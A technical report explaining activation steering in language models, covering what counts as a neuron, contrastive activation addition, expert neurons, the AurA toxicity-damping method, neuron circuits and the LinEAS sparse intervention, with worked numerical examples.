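# Whether concepts sit in a few neurons, and whether steering only those neurons limits side effects

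## What neurons, concepts and steering interventions are

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and uses the final list to predict the next word or piece of a word. Steering alters some of the intermediate numbers while the model runs. A suitable alteration makes the model write less abusive text, or bring up football whatever the prompt was about. The method needs only some example sentences and little or no training.

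Steering usually has side effects. A model pushed away from toxic (insulting or abusive) language may also become less fluent or worse at exam questions. One proposed remedy is to change only the numbers related to toxicity. This can work only if such numbers exist and are few enough to pick out, which some researchers doubt. Others accept that they exist and can be picked out, but doubt that changing fewer numbers causes less damage.

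### From one activation vector to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that appears in many steering experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of 32 layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, sets out the arithmetic: a layer does not replace the vector that it receives but computes something from it and adds the result. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling along the way, one layer performs two additions:

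h ← h + attention(h, vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + feed-forward(h)

Attention brings in information from other tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers. A matrix mixes these 32 vectors into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. The feed-forward part handles one token at a time. It widens the vector from 4,096 to 11,008 numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, narrows the result back to 4,096 and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

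All these intermediate numbers are called activations, and an activation vector is the list of them at one place in the model for one token. Steering alters the activations, which change with each input, unlike the matrices.

### Three things called a neuron

In this literature, a "neuron" is one coordinate of an activation vector, but the choice of vector varies between papers. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) use the residual stream at a single layer, which gives 2,560 neurons in Google's Gemma-3 4B and 2,048 in Alibaba's Qwen-3 1.7B. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) use the outputs of the feed-forward matrices at every layer, before the non-linear function, and leave out attention. A third option is the output of an attention head, which is where *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) describes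 steering, with one steering vector for each head.

Llama 2 7B shows how far the counts diverge:

| Activation vector | Coordinates in one layer | Coordinates in all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention-head outputs | 32 heads × 128 = 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward matrix outputs | 11,008 + 11,008 + 4,096 = 26,112 | 835,584 |

The 11,008 appears twice because Llama 2 widens the vector with two matrices side by side. Suppose an experimenter alters every residual-stream coordinate at one layer and reports having changed all the neurons there. Those 4,096 numbers are about half a percent of the pool in which Suau and colleagues search, so the same intervention would look extremely selective by their count.

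Percentages are also hard to compare without knowing the total. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports an intervention's support, meaning the coordinates it changes, as a percentage of all the coordinates it could have changed. Its interventions act on the outputs of normalisation steps across the whole model. Qwen-7B has roughly 100,000 such coordinates, so a support of 1 percent is about 1,000 coordinates. In Gemma-3 4B, 1 percent of a single residual-stream vector would be about 26 coordinates.

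The choice of vector affects findings as well as counts. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) scores single "units" as detectors of concepts, and covers several kinds of matrix inside the transformer layer. It found good detectors mostly after the matrices that widen the vector and hardly any after those that project it back. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "atomic unit" instead of "neuron". An atomic unit is one column of a matrix, whereas a traditional neuron corresponds to a row. When the matrix multiplies a vector, each input coordinate scales one column, and the paper's method steers by changing that coordinate. This report uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a vector, and specifies which vector wherever it matters.

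Any such count also includes only what the experimenter changes directly. Every later layer computes from the altered stream, so changing one coordinate at layer 10 will normally shift thousands by layer 20.

### Concepts, directions and the steering vector

A concept here is a property of text that people can label, such as toxicity, a topic or a language. Researchers define it with two sets of examples, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. Suau and colleagues define toxicity by 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments. For a topic like football, Fereidouni and colleagues use 700 sentences that contain the concept and 700 drawn from other concepts. Any other difference between the sets, such as length, register or punctuation, also affects the measurement.

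The usual way to turn the two piles into an intervention is contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They try to keep stray differences out by using pairs of prompts that share the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The experimenter runs both piles through the model, records the activation vector at one layer, and averages within each pile. The steering vector v is the difference between the averages:

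v = (mean activation on target examples) − (mean activation on source examples)

Target examples show the behaviour to steer towards, source examples the behaviour to steer away from. While the model generates text, the experimenter then replaces the activation vector h at that layer by

h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength. Panickssery and colleagues apply this to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. They tried all the layers and found the strongest effect in Llama 2 7B around layer 13. Large values of α spoiled the quality of the text. The recipe has changed little since: *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same difference and the same addition, with random vectors of equal length as a control.

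If each neuron is one axis of a space, a vector such as v is an arrow in that space, with a length and a direction. It may lie along a single axis or at an angle to all of them, so a concept can have its own direction without having its own neuron. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rotation. When a set of perpendicular concept directions is rotated away from the axes, the directions remain perpendicular, but single neurons now respond to several concepts, which makes them polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also arise from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

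An example with three neurons shows what the update does. Let the average activation on toxic sentences be (2.0, 1.1, 0.4) and on non-toxic sentences (0.5, 1.0, 0.6). Steering away from toxicity makes the non-toxic pile the target, so

v = (0.5, 1.0, 0.6) − (2.0, 1.1, 0.4) = (−1.5, −0.1, 0.2)

Suppose that the model, part of the way through a sentence, has the activation vector h = (1.8, 3.0, −1.0), and set α = 2. The full update gives

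h + 2v = (1.8 − 3.0, 3.0 − 0.2, −1.0 + 0.4) = (−1.2, 2.8, −0.6)

All three neurons have moved. An intervention of this kind, which changes every neuron at the place where it acts, is dense. Now set the second and third entries of v to zero before adding:

h + 2 × (−1.5, 0, 0) = (−1.2, 3.0, −1.0)

This intervention is sparse, because it changes only a selected subset. Its support is one neuron out of three.

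In this example, the sparse change is almost as long as the dense one, 3.00 compared with 3.03 (length is the square root of the summed squares of the entries), because almost all of the difference between the piles was in the first neuron. If v had been (−0.9, 0.9, −0.8), which is nearly as long as the actual v, keeping only the first entry would have removed 40 percent of its length. The experimenter would then have to accept a weaker push or raise α, which would change the one remaining neuron much more than before.

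Steering can also multiply activations. Suau and colleagues dampen selected neurons by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 1, and Rodríguez and colleagues learn both a factor and an added amount for each neuron. The terms dense, sparse and support mean the same for these interventions as for addition.

### Scoring neurons and measuring damage

Choosing a subset of neurons requires a score for each one. The most common score in this debate is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn example with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly drawn example without it. For example, if a neuron's activations are 2.4, 1.9 and 0.7 on three toxic sentences and 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on three harmless ones, the toxic sentence has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.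 A value of 0.5 means that the neuron carries no information about the concept, and 1 means perfect separation. Values well below 0.5 are also informative, because they mean the neuron activates less when the concept is present. Fereidouni and colleagues keep neurons on both sides of 0.5, while Suau and colleagues select only those above it.

With 700 examples in each pile, an uninformative neuron scores within about 0.015 of 0.5 most of the time. A score of 0.55 is therefore very probably not noise, but a neuron with that score would be a poor guide to whether any given sentence was toxic. The score also measures only what an observer could infer from the neuron, not whether the model's output depends on it.

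Most of these papers use two general measures of side effects, perplexity and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed text, usually sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The four unsteered models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested score between 8 and 15. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its scores, like neuron counts, are not comparable across papers. Rodríguez and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers, while Fereidouni and colleagues report the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. Panickssery and colleagues also use that probability, but they cut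 the questions down to two options, so guessing alone yields a half.

A toxicity figure means little without such checks. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition at every layer of DeepSeek-7B, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.3 percent to 0.07 percent. But perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48 to 23 percent, slightly worse than guessing among four options. They treat the drop in toxicity as invalid because random sentences are not toxic either. Perplexity and MMLU catch this kind of collapse well, but they average over broad material, so a steered model that had become useless on one narrow subject could pass both.

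### An assumption and a rule

Two ideas stand behind sparse steering, and they are easy to run together.

The localisation assumption is that a concept is encoded in a small set of identifiable neurons. Suau and colleagues make this assumption when they describe expert neurons as "neurons that are responsible for encoding particular concepts". Minimal intervention is the rule that one should "only steer the smallest set of activations needed", as Rodríguez and colleagues put it, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

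Even if a concept sits in only a few neurons, steering only those neurons could be the wrong way to limit side effects. If the first neuron in the example were the only one that encodes toxicity, but it also responded to medical vocabulary, pushing it down by 3 would damage text about surgery. A gentler push spread over neurons in several layers might reach the same toxicity level with less harm. Many small shifts may also disrupt later layers less than one large shift.

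Conversely, a concept may be spread over thousands of coordinates while the next token depends mainly on a hundred of them. Changing only that hundred would then steer the output and leave the rest unchanged, even though the concept would not be stored in those coordinates alone. Feng and colleagues defend sparse steering on similar grounds. They argue that each coordinate promotes its own set of output tokens, so a dense update mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. This argument does not require any concept to be confined to a few coordinates. Fereidouni and colleagues give another reason to distinguish the neurons that encode a concept from those that need steering. A neuron may encode toxicity but already have a harmless value for the sentence in progress, in which case there is no reason to change it.

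The two ideas therefore need different evidence. Testing the localisation assumption requires comparing the selected neurons with the ones left out, both in what an observer can read from them and in how disabling them changes the output. Testing the rule requires comparing the side effects of interventions that change the target behaviour equally but act on different numbers of neurons. A sparse method that lowers toxicity with few side effects is equally consistent with a localised concept and with one spread across many neurons, a few of which can effectively change the output.

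## The view that concepts have their own neurons

The case for this view comes from two-step experiments. Researchers first look for neurons whose activations separate text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. They then force those neurons to a chosen value, or silence them, and check whether the concept appears in the output or disappears from it. This approach was first used in 2017, on a model that was not a transformer.

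### One neuron for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processes text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updating a single list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text so far. It was trained only to predict the next byte, and nobody labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

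To find out what the summary contained, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a linear classifier to the 4,096 final values. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. The classifier needed very few labelled examples, which suggested that only a few neurons mattered. One neuron stood out when they inspected each neuron's contribution. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier with access to all 4,096 neurons.

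The neuron also affected the text the network generated. Fixing its value at 1 throughout generation produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and fixing it at −1 produced complaints. The control was imperfect, since one of the supposedly negative samples begins "Great little item."

This is among the clearest evidence for a concept neuron, but the conditions were favourable. The network was trained only on product reviews, where so much of the wording depends on sentiment that representing it is unusually useful. The comparison with the full set of neurons shows that the other 4,095 add almost nothing to the one, but that would also be true if they held a second copy of the same information.

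### Expert neurons

Three researchers at Apple extended the search to transformers and to 1,641 concepts in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. Each concept was a word in one dictionary sense, defined by 100 to 1,000 sentences with the concept and up to 1,000 without it. For each sentence, they recorded each neuron's highest activation on any token. They then ranked the neurons by average precision, a metric related to the AUROC. To compute it, they sorted the sentences from highest to lowest activation, calculated at each sentence with the concept what share of the sentences so far contained it, and averaged those shares. For example, a neuron with activations of 2.4, 1.9 and 0.7 on three toxic sentences and 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on three harmless ones gets shares of 1, 1 and 3/4, so its average precision is 0.92. The paper calls the top-ranked neurons "experts".

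In RoBERTa-L, a model with 221,184 candidate neurons, almost every ordinary word sense had at least one neuron with an average precision above 0.90. The median concept had seven neurons above 0.95. To test whether such neurons affect the output, the researchers took the neurons in GPT-2 Large with the highest average precision for a concept and set them to their median value when the concept is present. They did this with 50 of the model's 414,720 neurons for "football" and had it continue the abstract of their own paper. The continuation mentioned coaches and shooting angles, and it used the paper's abbreviation for transformer models to mean people who specialise in throwing and catching.

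Forcing more experts strengthened the effect in another run, which used the prompt "Once upon a time" and the concept "bird". With 40 experts forced, the text contained no birds. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 80, it described our ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, which is only 0.048 percent of the neurons, the model mostly repeated the word "bird".

The high detection scores are weaker evidence for concept neurons than they seem, because 1,344 of the concepts compare sentences that contain a keyword with sentences that do not. A neuron that responds only to the word "football", and not to the sport, would score almost perfectly. The remaining 297 concepts avoid this problem by using the same word in both sets with different meanings, such as "chair" for a professorship and for a seat. In each model studied, at most 17 of these 297 concepts had a neuron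 that scored above 0.985. The generated text is better evidence that experts respond to meaning. Forcing the experts for "lead" the metal produced text about nickel, zinc and copper, while forcing those for a lead in a race produced text that mentioned a podium.

Concepts can also share expert neurons. The researchers took the top 1 percent of neurons for each concept and measured the overlap between two concepts as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. "Chair" (the seat) and "table" had an overlap of 0.46. The paper's results therefore fit better with related concepts sharing small groups of neurons than with each concept having its own group.

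The paper also offers a theory of why forcing works. It starts from an identity for the probability of a text x given that it contains a concept c:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) × p(x)

The factor p(x) measures how plausible x is as language, and p(c | x) measures how clearly x shows the concept. Earlier methods steered the model by attaching an external classifier to supply p(c | x). The researchers hypothesize that the model already contains such a classifier, made up of its expert neurons, and uses it to generate text. Forcing the experts makes the model behave as if the concept had already come up. On this account, the model repeated "bird bird bird" because so many experts were forced that p(c | x) overwhelmed p(x).

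*Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) keeps this theory and most of the method, but sets the forced neurons to their mean activation on sentences with the concept. In GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters), forcing as few as three neurons could steer the text. The team also tested gender bias with 1,037 sentence openings about people in various occupations. They forced expert neurons for "woman" or "man" until the model was equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". This took a median of 15 neurons, or 0.0067 percent of the total, and perplexity was lower than with two rival methods.

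These rankings score each neuron separately, but a concept that no single neuron detects well might be easy to detect from three together. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* raises this possibility for words with several senses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such sets with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept using only a few neurons. They examined whether certain "context neurons" respond to only one thing. They also listed many polysemantic neurons, so using sparse probing does not require assuming that every concept has its own neurons.

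### Neurons for facts

A neuron can detect a concept perfectly without affecting the next word. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) by ranking neurons according to their contribution to the answer. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, using facts that fit a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They started from the idea that feed-forward layers act as a memory. Each neuron in the widened part of the layer has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it, and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream when active. If the model stores a fact, a natural place for it would be a neuron that activates on "capital of Ireland" and adds something that makes "Dublin" more likely.

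Dai and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation v, the score is

attribution = v × (average over a from 0 to 1 of the gradient of the answer's probability, with the neuron set to a × v)

The gradient measures how much the probability of the right answer would change if the neuron's value rose slightly. Averaging it along the whole path from zero to v matters because a neuron may have had its effect early on the path. The gradient at v would then be close to zero, and the neuron would look unimportant.

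A neuron may still score highly because of how one prompt is phrased. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) explains that the method therefore uses several prompts for the same fact and keeps only the neurons that score highly on a set share of them. Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing the feed-forward weights of these neurons, without retraining the model. They presented these edits as preliminary, and later researchers have disputed that the neurons store the facts.

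### AurA, step by step

Forcing expert neurons to activate brings a concept into the text, but removing a concept is harder. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues note that setting the experts to zero failed to suppress concepts in the earlier self-conditioning work. This counts against the view that a concept sits in its experts, since turning them off should then remove it. The paper's method, AurA (short for "AUROC adaptation"), turns neurons down by different amounts instead of switching them off.

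AurA begins with the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. For every comment it records each candidate neuron's highest activation over the tokens, and from these values it computes the neuron's AUROC, which serves as the measure of expertise. Neurons at or below 0.5 stay as they are. Every neuron m above 0.5 gets a damping factor

α_m = 1 − 2 × (AUROC_m − 0.5)

and the model from then on uses α_m × z_m wherever it would have used the activation z_m. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 has a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so an activation of 3.0 becomes 1.5. With an AUROC of 0.52 the factor is 0.96, and the same activation becomes 2.88. A perfect detector would have a factor of 0 and fall silent. The method has no strength setting to tune. It also costs nothing at run time, because multiplying a neuron's activation by α_m before the non-linear function is equivalent to multiplying one row of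 a weight matrix, and its bias, by α_m once and for all.

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues gave each model 5,000 prompts and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The score is the probability that a classifier labels at least one of the 25 as toxic. They compared AurA with silencing the top k experts, and chose for each model the k that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

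| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, top k silenced | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, top k silenced | Perplexity, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
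| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA reduced toxicity in all seven models, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2. Silencing had little effect in five of them but reduced toxicity more than AurA did in Llama 2 and Mistral, the two with a newer type of feed-forward layer. AurA's effect was fairly specific to toxic text. In MPT-7B, perplexity on toxic comments doubled, from about 197 to 398, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 6 percent.

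The steered models did worse on other measures. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Falcon-7B's exact matches fell from 38.2 to 22.7 percent. Part of that drop occurred because the steered model answered in full sentences, which the scoring rule rejected, but about 9 points remained when Suau and colleagues allowed for this. Human judges compared steered and unsteered continuations in pairs. They found the AurA version less toxic in 35 percent of cases and more toxic in 14 percent, but less coherent in 32 percent and more coherent in 14 percent. For Llama 2, they found the unsteered text more coherent half of the time.

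The most useful result for the localisation assumption is a control on MPT-7B in which Suau and colleagues damped randomly chosen neurons instead of expert neurons. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed. The ranking therefore picks out neurons that matter more for toxicity than others do.

It does not follow that these neurons are few. AurA changes every neuron above chance, and "above chance" is a very low bar. If a neuron carries no information about toxicity, its measured AUROC will still miss 0.5 by about 0.014 in a sample of this size, and it will land above 0.5 half of the time. MPT-7B has 655,360 candidate neurons, so the selected set could well run to hundreds of thousands, many of them there by luck. (The count could also be well above or below half, because a longer comment gives every neuron more chances of a high maximum. If toxic comments differ in length from harmless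 ones, all the scores shift together.)

The experiments with uniform damping confirm that the set is large. When Suau and colleagues multiplied the activations of the top experts in MPT-7B by 0.5, perplexity stayed stable up to about 4,000 neurons, or 0.6 percent of the candidates. They describe the set of neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 as "much larger" than the best k. Damping that whole set by one constant factor raised perplexity above 1,000, even with the best constant they could find. AurA avoids this because most of its changes are tiny. A neuron that is above 0.5 by chance typically loses about 3 percent of its activation, while the strongest experts, with an AUROC of around 0.85 to 0.90, lose 70 to 80 percent.

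AurA changes too many neurons to count as very sparse, but it makes large changes to only a few of them. Its results alone do not show whether a small core of neurons accounts for most toxicity or a great many neurons each contribute a little. In MPT-7B, damping the best 4,000 neurons by half reduced toxicity slightly more than AurA did (2.3-fold compared with 1.8-fold), but it also raised perplexity more (by 0.92 compared with 0.34). That favours the small core, though 4,000 neurons is far more than a single sentiment neuron.

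### Why feed-forward neurons could be natural units

A general reason to doubt that single neurons mean anything is that the axes of activation space look like an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Supporters of neuron-level analysis answer that in some parts of the model, they are not.

The residual stream's 4,096 axes, or neurons, are more or less arbitrary. Layers read from the stream through matrices and add their results back to it, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to undo the rotation, and get a model with different neurons and identical output (the normalisation steps need a small extra adjustment).

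This trick fails inside the feed-forward layer. After widening the vector, the layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, and a rotation changes what that function does. For example, a layer might have two neurons and use ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the two values are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The layer's behaviour therefore depends on which axes it uses.

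Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Training can make use of it because a neuron with its own non-linear function can stay at zero until a particular pattern occurs. A direction that runs diagonally across many neurons has no such function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) adopt this argument in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to explain why they find small sets of effective neurons at this point in the model and not elsewhere. The argument also fits *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, where good detectors were common after the matrices that widen the vector and rare after those that narrow it.

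A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, and the pressure to mix concepts may be stronger in a model that has more concepts than neurons. The argument also doesn't support methods that select single coordinates of the residual stream, as Fereidouni and colleagues do. Even AurA's candidates include the narrowed output of each feed-forward layer, which has no privileged axes.

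Arora and colleagues add that concepts may be more likely to have their own neurons in newer architectures. Recent models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers and is close to zero if either is. This may let a layer hold more concepts while keeping few neurons active at once. In the AurA experiments, silencing a limited number of expert neurons cut toxicity most in Llama 2 and Mistral, the only two gated models tested. Two models are weak evidence that gating explains the difference, and Suau and colleagues leave the cause open.

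### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Before 2026, most researchers who traced how a model arrives at an output had stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis, and many used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is an extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hoped that each direction would correspond to one concept. Arora and colleagues tested whether SAEs were necessary for this tracing.

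They looked for circuits, which are small parts of the model that are each enough to produce a given behaviour. The behaviour here was making verbs agree with their subjects. The model should score "have" above "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 sentence pairs for finding each circuit and 40 more for testing it.

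They ranked the neurons by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation between the singular and the plural sentence by the neuron's effect on the score difference. A plain gradient estimates that effect poorly because the model contains many non-linear operations. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over many small steps. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which works on a simplified copy of the model. For a given sentence, the copy fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the gating function at the values they had when the original model processed that sentence. What remains is almost linear, so a single gradient calculation can divide the output among the neurons. Gated layers need one correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The gradient counts such a product twice, so RelP halves it.

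The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit. Testing it means replacing activations in the original model, not in the simplified copy, by their averages over the dataset. If m is the score difference between the verbs, then

faithfulness = (m with all neurons outside the circuit averaged − m with all neurons averaged) / (m for the intact model − m with all neurons averaged)

Suppose that m is 4.0 for the intact model, 0.5 with every neuron set to its average activation, and 3.8 when only the circuit keeps its real activations. The faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.94. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons averaged and all the others keeping their real activations. A good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness. Completeness is the test that was missing for the sentiment neuron, since it would stay high if the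 remaining neurons also held the information.

About 200 feed-forward neurons came close to perfect on both. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 such neurons for each token, and a neuron used at two tokens counts twice toward the 200. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE directions, whereas with integrated gradients they had been somewhat larger. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern.

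Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer after it narrows the vector, where the axes are not privileged. Circuits made of those output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the neurons inside the layer. Much of the bad reputation of neurons in circuit research may therefore come from testing the output coordinates instead of the neurons inside the layer.

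Many of the selected neurons make sense for the task. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another responds just before forms of the verb "be". Others are harder to label, such as one with high positive values on the English word "it" and strongly negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a few neurons can account for a model's behaviour, but each circuit covers only one grammatical choice in one sentence template. Toxicity includes insults, threats, slurs and much else. If each of these had its own circuit of 200 neurons, the whole concept could still involve many thousands.

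Arora and colleagues also examined a task closer to what people usually mean by a concept, asking the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Answering requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in ways that fit the group's label. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer.

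One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Across 50 questions of the same form, the researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. In more than half of the questions, changing this neuron alone switched the model's answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Like the sentiment neuron found nine years earlier, it has a readable meaning and a large effect on the output, but it is in a modern general-purpose model. The experiment used only questions of this one form, so it does not show whether the neuron plays the same part in ordinary prose about capitals, or what else turning it down there would change.

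## The argument for changing as few neurons as possible

If a few neurons have most of the influence over a behaviour, changing only those seems an obvious way to leave the rest of the model alone. A dense steering vector is the difference between the neurons' average activations on two sets of text. A neuron's average is almost never exactly the same on both sets, so the vector has a non-zero entry for nearly every neuron, including those that have nothing to do with the concept.

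### The premises and an example

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dense vector shifts many neurons that carry no information about the concept.
2. Shifting those neurons cannot help to produce the intended change.
3. Shifting them may cause unintended changes, because later layers use them for other things.
4. Therefore, dropping those shifts keeps the intended effect and can only reduce the side effects.

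An example with three neurons shows how changing fewer of them can limit side effects. Let the dense shift be (2, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose later layers respond to the shift through readouts, each a list with one weight per neuron. The size of an effect is the sum of each neuron's shift times its weight. The readout for the target behaviour is (1, 0, 0), and the readout for an unrelated behaviour is (0, 1, 1).

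| Shift | Effect on the target | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Sparse: (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The sparse shift has the same effect on the target and no side effect, but only because the two readouts use different neurons, an assumption missing from the three premises. If the side readout were (1, 0, 0), both shifts would have a side effect of 2, and sparsity would not help. If it were (0.5, −1, −1), the dense shift would have a side effect of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the sparse one a side effect of 1, because the two small shifts, which don't affect the target, offset the side effect of the large one. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the neurons that control the target are not the ones that control everything else, and polysemantic neurons directly threaten that premise.

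The premise that dense vectors contain many useless shifts is better supported, at least when there are few examples. Suppose a steering vector covers 4,096 neurons, each varying independently between sentences with a standard deviation of 1. An average over 32 sentences is then typically off by about 0.18, and the difference between two such averages by 0.25. Across all 4,096 neurons, these errors form a vector of length 0.25 × √4096 = 16. If the concept shifts 100 neurons by 1 each, the part of the steering vector due to the concept has a length of only 10. Most of the push would be noise, and setting the small entries to zero would remove nearly all of that noise. With 1,000 sentences in each average, the noise shrinks to a length of about 3. Real neurons are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that sparsity should help most where data is scarce.

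The two methods below look for a small set of neurons and change only those, whereas GAPS also spares neurons that already have a harmless value.

### How LinEAS learns what to leave alone

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) is the method that Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple. It gives every neuron a scale ω and a shift b, and replaces the neuron's activation z by

ω × z + b

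When ω = 1 and b = 0, the neuron is unchanged. Training uses two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and adjusts the scales and shifts so that the model's activations on the toxic sentences resemble those on the non-toxic ones.

The measure of resemblance here is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. For one neuron, this is the average squared gap between its activations on the steered source sentences and on the target sentences, after both lists are sorted and paired in order. If a neuron has activations of 1, 3 and 5 on three toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 on three harmless ones, the squared gaps are 1, 4 and 9, and the distance is 4.67. Adding the difference in means, −2, to the toxic activations gives −1, 1 and 3 and reduces the distance to 0.67. Multiplying the original activations by 0.5 and then subtracting 0.5 gives 0, 1 and 2, which reduces the distance to zero.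 Matching the spread as well as the average is meant to keep activations within the range that later layers received in training.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, presents an earlier method, Lin-AcT, that uses the same formula for the intervention. Lin-AcT solves for each layer's scales and shifts separately, as if the other layers were fixed. But a change at layer 5 alters what layer 6 receives, so corrections that are right one at a time may overshoot together. LinEAS runs the source sentences through the model with all interventions in place, adds up the distances over every neuron in every layer, and adjusts all scales and shifts together by gradient descent. This takes about nine minutes with 32 sentences in each set, compared with 16 seconds for Lin-AcT.

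Training all layers together also makes it possible to ask which neurons could be left out. LinEAS adds a penalty to the summed distances, called a sparse group lasso:

penalty = γ × (λ₁R₁ + λ_G R_G)

R₁ = sum over layers of (sum of |ω − 1| + sum of |b|)

R_G = sum over layers of √d × (length of ω − 1 + length of b)

Here ω and b are the lists of scales and shifts in one layer, and d is the number of neurons in that layer. R₁ penalizes each neuron's change separately, while R_G penalizes the changes in a layer as a whole, which favours leaving entire layers untouched. λ₁ and λ_G set the balance between the two penalties, and γ sets their overall strength.

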